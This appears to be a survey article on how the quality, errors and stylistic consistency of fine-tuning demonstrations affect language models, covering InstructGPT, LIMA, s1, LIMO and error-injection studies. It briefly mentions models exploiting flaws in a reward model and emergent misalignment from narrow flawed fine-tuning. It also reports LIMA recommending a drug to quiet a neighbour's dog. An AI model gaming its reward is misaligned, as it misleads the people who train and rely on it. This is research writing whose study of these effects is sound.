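# How sensitive supervised fine-tuning is to the quality and consistency of demonstrations

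## How a model is trained from demonstrations and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training in which a language model learns to act as an assistant by imitating example answers. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs a prompt with an answer. In the classic process, a fairly small group of hired labellers writes these answers. Labellers then compare answers that the model produces, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The demonstrations are a tiny fraction of the text the model learns from. Researchers disagree about how much the finished assistant depends on them and how much harm careless or contradictory ones do, and much of that disagreement stems from details of the procedure.

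### The base model

Training starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its earlier training raised the probability of the token that came next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal of that earlier training as making the model's distribution over texts as close as possible to that of the training corpus.

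That goal does not include helping anyone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two hand-picked examples from GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI published in 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story-writing assignments. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. Both are plausible continuations, since exercise sheets look like that.

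Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch and describe two remedies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy behaviour that people find desirable, without specifying what makes it desirable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers try to infer the standard behind people's judgements, express it as a numerical reward, and train the model to increase that reward. Developers usually use SFT first, then RLHF.

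### The three steps in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues documented in unusual detail the human data behind InstructGPT, the now outdated family of assistants they built from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank model answers, and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers graded these replies from 1 to 7, with a soft cut-off at 6. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers described their final selection as subjective.

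In the first step, labellers wrote demonstrations and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The training set held 12,725 prompts, 11,295 written by labellers and 1,430 by customers. That count overstates the number of separate human decisions, because a labeller would often write one instruction with several worked cases, and the researchers would sample different cases to make several training items from it. Half of the answers to labeller-written prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, roughly a dozen words.

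The second step produced a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. Labellers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt, most of them written by SFT models, and ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,207 training prompts gave far more comparisons than that. The reward model learns scores r that predict the choices through the formula

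$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the answers. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of two points predicts that labellers choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. For reasons of cost only one labeller judged most comparisons, although labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

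Reinforcement learning came third, on 31,144 customer prompts with no human labels at all. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the model towards answers that score well. A KL penalty holds it back. From each score the procedure subtracts

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

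in which the two π terms are the probabilities that the model in training and the SFT model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses about 0.05 points. The penalty is there because the reward model is a rough instrument: a model free to chase the score will eventually find answers that the reward model overrates.

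The SFT stage therefore reaches the finished model by several routes. Reinforcement learning starts from an SFT model, the KL penalty ties the result to that same model, and SFT models wrote most of the answers that the labellers compared. (The starting model was a separate one. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for two passes over the demonstrations, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, whereas the SFT model in their published comparisons had sixteen passes.)

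Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. Fine-tuning the largest SFT model took only 4.9, and the largest reinforcement-learning run took 60. Yet labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They rated the plain SFT models above GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt, but below the models that had gone through all three steps.

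### Later variants

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the preference stage does not need a separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has a closed-form optimum, so the paper's method, DPO, can calculate a reward from the model's own probabilities. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the model and its probability under a reference model. Training then becomes a simple classification task over pairs, in which the preferred answer should have the higher implicit reward. The reference is normally the SFT model. Where none is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred answers alone, which is also a form of SFT. DPO therefore still depends on a first stage of imitation. It also retains the KL penalty implicitly, through the reference model, as *A Survey of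 Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

Recent recipes have more stages and use far larger data sets. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a third stage of reinforcement learning after SFT and preference tuning. This stage combines verifiable rewards (a program checks the answer, as in mathematics) with scores from a language model acting as judge. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses the public Olmo data for ordinary instruction-following, which provided 1,944,341 SFT examples and 258,622 preference pairs for training after malformed items were removed. That is about 150 times as many demonstrations as InstructGPT had.

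Human judgement is now used in fewer parts of training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by a short reinforcement-learning stage that uses verifiable rewards where possible and a learned reward model only for prompts without a clear right answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses no new human annotation and leaves training against a learned reward model until last, so that the model has less time to exploit flaws in that reward. InstructGPT's numbers are therefore a poor guide to the scale of current work. These pipelines still begin with imitation, however, and the mathematics behind it has not changed.

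### What the SFT loss rewards

For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y made of T tokens, the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum equals minus the log of the probability of the whole answer. Training lowers the average of this sum over all demonstrations, which makes the labellers' answers more probable under the model.

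Labellers do not all write the same answer, and probabilities must sum to one, so the model cannot give full probability to everything it sees. Let q(y | x) be the share of labellers who would answer prompt x with y. The average loss on that prompt is then

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of the labellers' answers, measures how much those answers vary, and the model cannot change it. The second term measures how far the model's distribution is from the labellers'. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal imitator gives the same answers as the labellers in the same proportions.

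Suppose seven in ten labellers refuse a borderline request and three comply. If the model refuses with probability p, its average loss (ignoring differences of wording) is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. The loss is 0.69 for a model that refuses half the time. It rises to 1.39 for a model that refuses 99% of the time, because that model gives only 1% probability to what three in ten labellers did. The loss doesn't depend on which response was correct, so even if the company's policy was to refuse, a model that minimises the loss would still comply 30% of the time.

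This standard result appears as a formal claim in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023), a study of artificial agents that learn signalling codes from one another. There, an imitator that learns from several experts in equal shares ends up producing their languages in equal shares. *Transcendence* (2024) also assumes several experts who answer the same inputs and a learner that fits the average of their answer distributions, and it examines when the learner can outperform the best expert. Even under these simple assumptions, the learner sometimes cannot do so unless something else modifies the distribution it has learned.

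*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) replaces the simplifying assumption of equal shares with weights that depend on the input, so an expert counts for more on the kinds of question they tend to answer. In a team of 40, someone who wrote a fortieth of all the demonstrations but nearly all the ones about tax law supplies almost the whole mixture on tax law, including its mistakes.

Reproducing the mixture of answers in the demonstrations is not always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper whose method InstructGPT follows, makes two related criticisms of maximising the likelihood of human text. The first is that the objective does not distinguish important errors from unimportant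 ones. A wrong drug dose and an unusual adjective carry the same weight in the loss if they are equally improbable tokens. The second is that the objective gives the model an incentive to put probability on every demonstration, including poor ones.

Real training only approximates the ideal. Hardly any prompts come with answers from ten people, so the model has to pool demonstrations from prompts it represents as similar, and which prompts those are depends on what it learned before SFT. The sampling method also affects which answers people see. A system that always returned the likelier of the two responses to the borderline request would refuse every time.

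Loss on demonstrations held back from training can be a poor guide to how people will rate a model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes over the demonstrations. The held-out loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but human ratings and reward model scores both improved with more epochs. The researchers chose their final SFT models by reward model score because it predicted human preferences better than the held-out loss did.

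The gap probably arises because the two measures test different things. Held-out loss depends on the probability that the model gives to the exact words a labeller wrote, while a rater judges the quality of a single answer. A model can become far too confident in one phrasing, score badly on held-out loss, and still write better answers. The mixture result therefore describes the direction in which minimising the loss moves the model, but does not predict its precise behaviour after sixteen epochs. An experiment that reports only held-out loss provides little evidence about whether bad demonstrations made the assistant worse.

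### What can be wrong with a demonstration

People can mean different defects when they call a demonstration "low-quality". The content may be wrong, as with a false date or a program that does not run. The content may be right but the writing poor. Or the answer may be correct and well written but differ from the other demonstrations in wording, layout or approach, as with a chatty paragraph among numbered lists. This last defect lowers what this report calls style consistency, which is a property of the set and can only be judged by comparing answers.

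Differences in how labellers apply a rule are also invisible in any single answer, since the seven who refuse and the three who comply may each have written an impeccable reply. Some of this inconsistency comes from the instructions labellers receive. InstructGPT's researchers revised their labelling instructions during the project, partly because some had turned out to be confusing or inconsistent. They also told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A demonstration could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still fall short of the standard used in those evaluations.

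All of these can involve random or systematic error. Random errors, such as typing slips or misread questions, differ from one labeller or example to the next. Systematic error is the same mistake across many examples, caused for instance by a misconception that most labellers share or a bad line in the instructions. The error share, meaning the fraction of training examples that are wrong, does not distinguish between the two.

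Suppose that 60% of the demonstrated answers to some type of question are wrong. If the errors are spread over thirty different wrong answers at 2% each, the right answer, at 40%, is still by far the most probable. If the errors all give the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the most probable. A perfect imitator that samples from the full mixture of answers errs equally often in both cases, so the difference appears only when something later favours the most probable answer. Systematic errors are also easier to learn, because a model can learn the error as a rule for that type of question and apply it to new prompts, whereas errors unrelated to the prompt contain no pattern to generalise.

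Whether variation between labellers looks random or systematic can depend on whether one knows who gave each response. Each of the ten labellers facing the borderline request may follow a private rule consistently, but when their responses are pooled without names, they look like random choices with a 70/30 split. The preference stage also has systematic errors. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions that had a fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their instruction to labellers to reward epistemic humility. Forty careful people following that instruction would all lean the same way, so hiring more of them would not have corrected the bias.

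### Three views

On one view, a small, careful and uniform set of demonstrations is decisive, and adding more examples of mixed quality makes the model worse. On a second view, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches form and can tolerate many errors of content. This view rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that SFT mainly selects a format for using it. On a third view, flawed demonstrations affect the model's behaviour beyond their subject. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

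These views overlap more than their usual summaries suggest, since someone who thinks that SFT only selects a format can also agree that few examples are needed. Their proponents disagree about whether a thousand good examples are enough, whether differences between writers are harmful, and whether a model averages out mistakes or copies them. They also disagree about what share of bad examples it takes to change a model's general behaviour, whether later training repairs a poor first stage, and how much disagreement among labellers the preference stage can tolerate.

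## The view that a small, careful, uniform set is decisive

The best-known case for small sets is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a team based mostly at Meta. The team proposed that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Alignment, their word for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and inferred from it that a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a strong base model into an assistant.

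### Why a few examples might be enough

GPT-3 could already continue a request with either an answer or more exercises, and on this view SFT only has to make the answer the usual continuation. Picking out a format takes far less evidence than supplying knowledge, for which the demonstrations would have to cover everything users ask about, and a thousand would be far too few.

Zhou and colleagues offer no formal model, but a toy calculation shows how the numbers could be so small. Treat the base model as a mixture of formats f, each with a prior weight P(f). After n demonstrations, the weight of a format becomes

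$$P(f \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(f)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, f)$$

Suppose the helpful-answer format starts at odds of one to a thousand against everything else, and each demonstration is ten times as probable under it as under the rest. Three demonstrations bring the odds to even, and six bring them to a thousand to one in favour. This arithmetic explains why the number of demonstrations needed might depend so little on how much the model knows, although gradient descent isn't Bayesian updating and assistants are trained on more than six examples.

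Each example also counts for more in a small set. One demonstration in a set of 1,000 supplies a thousandth of the average loss, fifty times its share in a set of 50,000. Its share of the examples for a rare kind of request is much larger. In LIMA, 13 of the training prompts had toxic or malicious content. If two of the answers to those prompts had complied and the other eleven had refused, a model that imitated them perfectly would comply about 15% of the time on prompts of that kind.

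Uniformity also matters because an ideal imitator reproduces whatever mixture of styles the demonstrations contain, so adding more data with the same mixture can't make its style consistent.

The hypothesis is a weaker argument for checking that demonstrations are factually accurate. If SFT only selects a format, a well-formatted answer with a wrong date should do little damage.

### LIMA's thousand examples

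Zhou and colleagues took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half of them from its science and technology communities. They added 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts, and 50 items from the research collection Super-Natural Instructions. They wrote the last 200 prompts and answers themselves. The set contained about 750,000 tokens.

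LIMA aimed for varied prompts with answers in a similar style. It took the top Stack Exchange answer to a question if it scored at least 10, then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. It also rewrote the standard opening of wikiHow articles. The answers written for the dataset were meant to share one tone, and they often acknowledged the question before answering it. The paper reports that this consistent format generally helped in preliminary experiments.

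They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, for 15 epochs with no preference stage. As with InstructGPT, held-out loss was a poor guide to output quality. The model's fit to unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse during training while ChatGPT's grades for its output went up, so the researchers used 50 development prompts to pick a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

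Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants, using the versions available in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so workers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The results are still striking for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples without reinforcement learning.

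The test may have slightly favored LIMA. A second group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. According to a footnote, this group had significant contact with the one that wrote training prompts, which left some shared habits in the data.

The comparison with Alpaca is more informative about data than the one with GPT-4. Alpaca is a set of 52,000 instructions and answers from Stanford University. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on it, and raters tended to prefer LIMA, so more examples don't always produce a better model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of care or uniformity, because people wrote most of LIMA's answers, while a model, DaVinci003, wrote all of Alpaca's.

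### What LIMA's smaller experiments found

To separate the causes, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. They used 2,000 examples per set because training a model of this size on 1,000 was less stable. The model scored 0.5 points higher when trained on filtered Stack Exchange data than on unfiltered Stack Exchange data. It also scored higher with the filtered data than with wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The researchers took this as evidence that varied prompts help, though they granted that the two sources differ in other ways. Making the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16 times larger did not improve the grades.

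The half-point is the paper's closest measure of how much poor demonstrations hurt a model, but it is hard to interpret. The filter removed low-scoring, short and first-person answers together, so the effect of quality can't be separated from the effect of style. ChatGPT was also told to give the top grade only to answers that were complete and detailed and that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Nobody checked the facts in either set, and a model trained only on answers of at least 1,200 characters would probably do well on that scale even if its facts were no better.

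Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from very small additions to the training set. LIMA's training set had no conversations, and in ten live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. Failures fell to 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Separately, adding six examples with unusual layout requirements, such as a product page with named sections, greatly improved answers to other prompts that specified a structure. The model could then write a marketing plan to a given outline, although it had seen no marketing plans in training. Thirty dialogues can't teach a model much about the world, so it must already have had most of what it used. The tests are small (ten chats, a few prompts), but the drop in dialogue failures is too large to attribute to chance.

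The same sensitivity is a weakness in the safety results. The model trained with 13 safety examples replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to reply unsafely when the bad intent was implicit. Asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, it recommended a drug and explained the available forms. The 13 examples may have taught the model to recognise little beyond obviously bad requests. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer, and that writing training examples like theirs takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

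### Llama 2 and its annotation vendors

Meta also applied the idea to a much larger project, the family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Under the heading "Quality Is All You Need", the team reported that they started with public instruction data but found that many third-party sets lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. So they set aside millions of those examples and used a much smaller number that annotators wrote through outside vendors. They wrote that results notably improved, and cited LIMA as a similar finding.

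Meta's Llama 2 team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, about 27 times as many as LIMA used and twice as many as InstructGPT used. The team had compared 180 human-written answers with answers sampled from its SFT model and was surprised to find that the model's were often as good. It stopped because the money seemed better spent on preference comparisons, not because more demonstrations did harm. Meta eventually gathered more than 1.4 million of these comparisons.

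Touvron and colleagues also observed that different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different performance in the finished model. This is one of the most relevant remarks a large developer has published on how much labellers matter, but they give no figures and don't describe what the vendors did differently. The cause could be accuracy, style, or the prompts that annotators chose to write. Their claim about third-party data doesn't isolate the effect of quality either. Few of the discarded examples resembled a conversation with an assistant, so replacing them changed relevance along with quality.

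### Filtering Alpaca

A cleaner test is to remove the bad examples from a single set. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples for accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset, using the original Alpaca settings.

GPT-4 judged the outputs and preferred the models trained on the filtered data across four sets of test prompts. Another OpenAI model had chosen that data, and similar biases in the two could have inflated the difference, so the human comparison is a useful check. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, and by majority vote the model trained on filtered data won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

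The filtered models also beat models trained on 9,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. Both sets were the same size, so the selection itself must have helped. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the threshold to 4.0 and kept 39,000 examples, the advantage over full Alpaca mostly disappeared. They got a similar benefit with human-written data when they filtered Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by more than 5,000 employees of the company Databricks, down to 2,996.

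Two of their findings fit the small-set view less well. First, models trained on all 9,000 good examples did better than models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of them, and it took about 6,000 to match the original Alpaca, so a thousand examples don't seem to be enough for this task. Second, although discarding four-fifths of the data made the answers more pleasing, it slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The smaller model scored 38.8% when trained on the filtered set and 40.9% when trained on the full noisy set, while the larger model scored 46.1% and 47.9%.

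### A thousand examples for reasoning

In early 2025 two teams extended the claim to competition mathematics, which most researchers had assumed would require tens or hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas LIMA's examples were the first demonstrations its base model received.

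For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They dropped examples with formatting faults and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496 they sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring long reasoning. The final set of 1,000 also included some examples taken from trusted sources without that filtering. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the model's score on AIME24, the 30 problems of a hard American school competition in 2024, from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the researchers stopped the model from ending its thinking as it answered and appended the word "Wait".

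They also trained the same model on other selections from the pool, with these results (in per cent):

| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for variety alone | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The whole pool of 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

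MATH500 is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. Selection clearly matters when the budget is a thousand examples, although on AIME24 the difference between the chosen and the random set comes to four problems out of 30. The last row supports only half of the small-set view. A thousand examples did about as well as 59,000, but adding the other 58,000 did no visible harm either. (The pool wasn't rubbish, since the researchers had inspected its sources beforehand.)

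Muennighoff and colleagues had a model grade the solutions in the chosen set, and it accepted only 53.6% as correct. They had allowed errors on purpose, because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than the right answers. This is an even greater difficulty for this view, because the set is one of the standard examples of a careful small set, and nearly half its solutions are wrong. The researchers were careful about which questions they chose and how the solutions looked. They suggested that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that fine-tuning activated this ability, and they compared this to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

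In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the bolder claim that sophisticated reasoning can emerge from "minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations of cognitive processes", provided the model already has the knowledge and room to think at length. They narrowed tens of millions of problems to 817 that even strong reasoning models often failed. They gathered solutions from people and models, including DeepSeek-R1, kept those with correct answers, and then selected for clear structure, thorough explanation and frequent self-checking.

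Their model went from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME24 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. (The two teams measured the same starting model differently, which is why its AIME24 score is 16.5% here and 26.7% above.) Training the starting model instead on 100,000 random examples from NuminaMath, a large public collection, reduced its scores to 6.5% and 59.2%. This is unusually clear evidence that SFT on a large, ordinary set can damage a model, but NuminaMath's solutions are also a different kind of text from long, self-checking reasoning. When trained on 114,000 examples with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the same starting model reached 50.2% on AIME24, closing most of the gap with LIMO, but only 80.6% on MATH500.

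Ye and colleagues then tested solution quality directly by sorting solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels and training a model on each level. The model trained on the best level scored about 15 percentage points higher on AIME24 and 12 points higher on MATH500 than the model trained on the worst. Training on the higher levels also made the model's answers longer. Because the levels were defined by organisation, explanation and self-checking, the experiment is good evidence that how a demonstration is written matters, but it provides little evidence about the effect of incorrect demonstrations.

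Changing the starting model had a much larger effect. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture with less mathematics in its pretraining, scored 10.0% on AIME24 after fine-tuning on the same 817 examples. The difference between the two starting models was 47 points, three times the difference between the best and worst solutions. This result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis better than LIMA's own headline comparisons do. It also limits the sense in which the examples can be called decisive, because they were identical in both runs.

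The team reported a score of 44.6% on the 2025 AIME on its code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), and released a second version of the data set and model in July 2025.

Other researchers soon questioned how much of the benefit came from careful curation. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) claims that adding noise and irrelevant material to the small, clean datasets associated with *less is more* drastically improves reasoning. Its experiments include versions of the LIMO data with added personas, and its samples were chosen at random without filtering for quality.

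*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) measured how well models recover when someone inserts misleading steps into their reasoning, which ordinary benchmarks don't test. LIMO's 32-billion-parameter model had the worst recovery of those tested, despite decent scores when it worked alone. The researchers then trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the LIMO set and another on 600 hard examples that they had picked by the same principle. The two models had similar benchmark scores but differed markedly in how well they recovered.

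## The view that the first stage teaches form and tolerates errors

The superficial alignment hypothesis can also support nearly the opposite of LIMA's conclusion. Someone who accepts that a wrong date in a well-formatted answer does little damage will do little fact-checking, and may well prefer a large set of demonstrations with errors to a small one without them.

The s1 results already supported this view, since a grader accepted barely half of the set's solutions and the model still improved a great deal. But a single set can't show how much its errors harmed performance. Measuring that requires two sets that differ only in their errors, and since 2025 several teams have tried to build such pairs, mostly for mathematics.

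### Wrong answers and scrambled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used the same starting model as s1 and LIMO, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on reasoning traces, the long written working that a reasoning model produces before its final solution, including false starts and checks. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the 4,618 traces for hard mathematics problems, and all of them reached the right answer. The researchers damaged copies of this set in different ways, trained the starting model afresh on each copy, and averaged each trained model's scores on four mathematics tests.

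The starting model averaged 54.2% (the paper's table prints 56.7%, which doesn't match the four scores beside it). Training on correct traces raised the average to 66.3%. Training on an equal number of traces that all ended in a wrong answer raised it to 63.1%, only 3.2 points less.

The loss of 3.2 points is about a quarter of the improvement, but most of the difference comes from three of the 30 problems on AIME24. The experiment rules out a severe loss but can't distinguish a small loss from none.

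Li and colleagues also replaced digits in correct traces with random ones, which can produce statements like "1+1=3". The average was 64.5% with 20% of the digits replaced, 64.2% with 50% and 62.0% with 70%. It fell to 2.7% with every digit replaced, far below the model's starting average.

The digit frequencies help explain the collapse. If the replacements are spread evenly over the ten digits, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time in the 70% condition, because 30% of digits are untouched and a tenth of the replacements are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a model that picks the most probable digit can still calculate. Once every digit is random, the right one is no more likely than any other, and the demonstrations train the model to write random numbers. A consistent error, such as always writing 8 for 3, would have been a harder test of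 tolerance.

Removing every sentence that contained a phrase like "wait" or "let me think again" also did little harm (63.0%). Damage to the order of the argument was much worse. Li and colleagues had another model divide the traces into steps, then altered a third, two-thirds or all of the steps, with these average scores (in per cent):

| Change to the traces | A third of steps | Two-thirds | All |
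|---|---|---|---|
| Steps put in random order | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps exchanged for steps from other traces | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The model imitated this damage. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on exchanged steps, it would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar failure with shortened traces. The shortening removed useful self-corrections, so the student had to imitate transitions without the reasoning that justified them.

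All nine altered sets kept the final solution after the trace intact. The model trained with every step deleted was therefore trained only on correct, explained solutions, yet it still scored below its starting point. Training on ordinary short solutions from NuminaMath gave an even lower average, about 44%. Models could tolerate errors in the demonstrations, but correct solutions alone weren't enough to improve them.

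The model tolerated local errors in arguments that remained coherent overall. The results therefore support the view only if "form" includes the coherence of the argument as well as layout and tone. Most people would call a proof with its steps in random order wrong, so a defender of careful data could fairly cite the table as evidence that correctness matters.

### Filtering for correct answers

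If wrong answers do little harm, removing them should bring little benefit. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested this among more than 1,000 experiments on building a public reasoning data set. The researchers filtered 63,200 answers written by DeepSeek-R1, sampled 31,600 examples from what remained, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

For mathematics questions, fine-tuning on a random half of the answers gave an average score of 41.6% over eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The average was 40.0% with answers that a GPT model had verified and 41.9% with the full unfiltered set. Some filters looked better on code or science questions, but none clearly beat keeping everything in any subject. Answers in an earlier version of the data set had been checked by matching and running code. The team dropped answer filtering for the new version, which has 1.2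 million examples.

The choice of questions mattered more. Selecting questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's response to them, improved results by about 4% to 6% over random selection. The choice of teacher also mattered. QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on average. The experiment is weaker evidence about data with a high share of errors, because DeepSeek-R1 is a strong model and most of its unfiltered answers were probably right.

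*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a larger effect in the same direction. Training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3%. However, the filtered set was less than half the size, and the filter had mostly removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. Many tests of this question have the same confound. Models fail more often on hard problems, so keeping only correct answers also shifts the data toward easier problems. A lower score after filtering therefore doesn't necessarily mean that errors are harmless.

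Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned several models on one set or the other. Most were base models, whereas Li and colleagues' model had already been through instruction training.

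On five mathematics benchmarks, models trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained only on correct ones, and achieved 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models. The pattern held on tests of science, general reasoning and code. Because the mathematics results use 16 sampled responses per problem, chance affects them much less than it affects a difference of three AIME problems. The wrong set was slightly larger and probably contained more hard problems, so the errors may have reduced accuracy somewhat more than these figures show.

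Yu and colleagues also tested their models on the problems whose wrong solutions the models had trained on. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 21.5 points to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for its counterpart trained on correct solutions. If the models had memorised the errors, their accuracy on these problems should have collapsed. In a further test with only 512 correct traces, adding five wrong ones for each correct one raised a smaller model's average from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank when there were many correct traces.

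Their explanation is that a single slip, such as an arithmetic error, usually makes the final answer wrong but leaves the rest of the trace sound, so the model can still learn how to break a problem down and follow a derivation through. This is plausible, although a wrong answer doesn't show how much of the trace was sound. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), which studies whether later training removes such faults, analyzes 601 failed traces and finds that early errors typically carried through to the end. Even then, most later steps may be valid operations on a wrong number.

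### Steps with no connection to the problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran a more radical experiment in *Beyond Semantics*, using steps that didn't match the problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a trace of the standard search algorithm A\* listing the cells it explored and their costs, and a correct path. A second data set kept the same mazes and paths but shuffled the traces among them, so that every trace described a search through a different maze. A program could check each step to determine whether a trace made sense.

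The model trained on 500,000 examples with paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the type it had trained on. Training with correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. On a second type of maze, generated by a different method, the model solved 56.2% after training with correct traces and 89.1% after training with swapped ones. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for the maze they were given.

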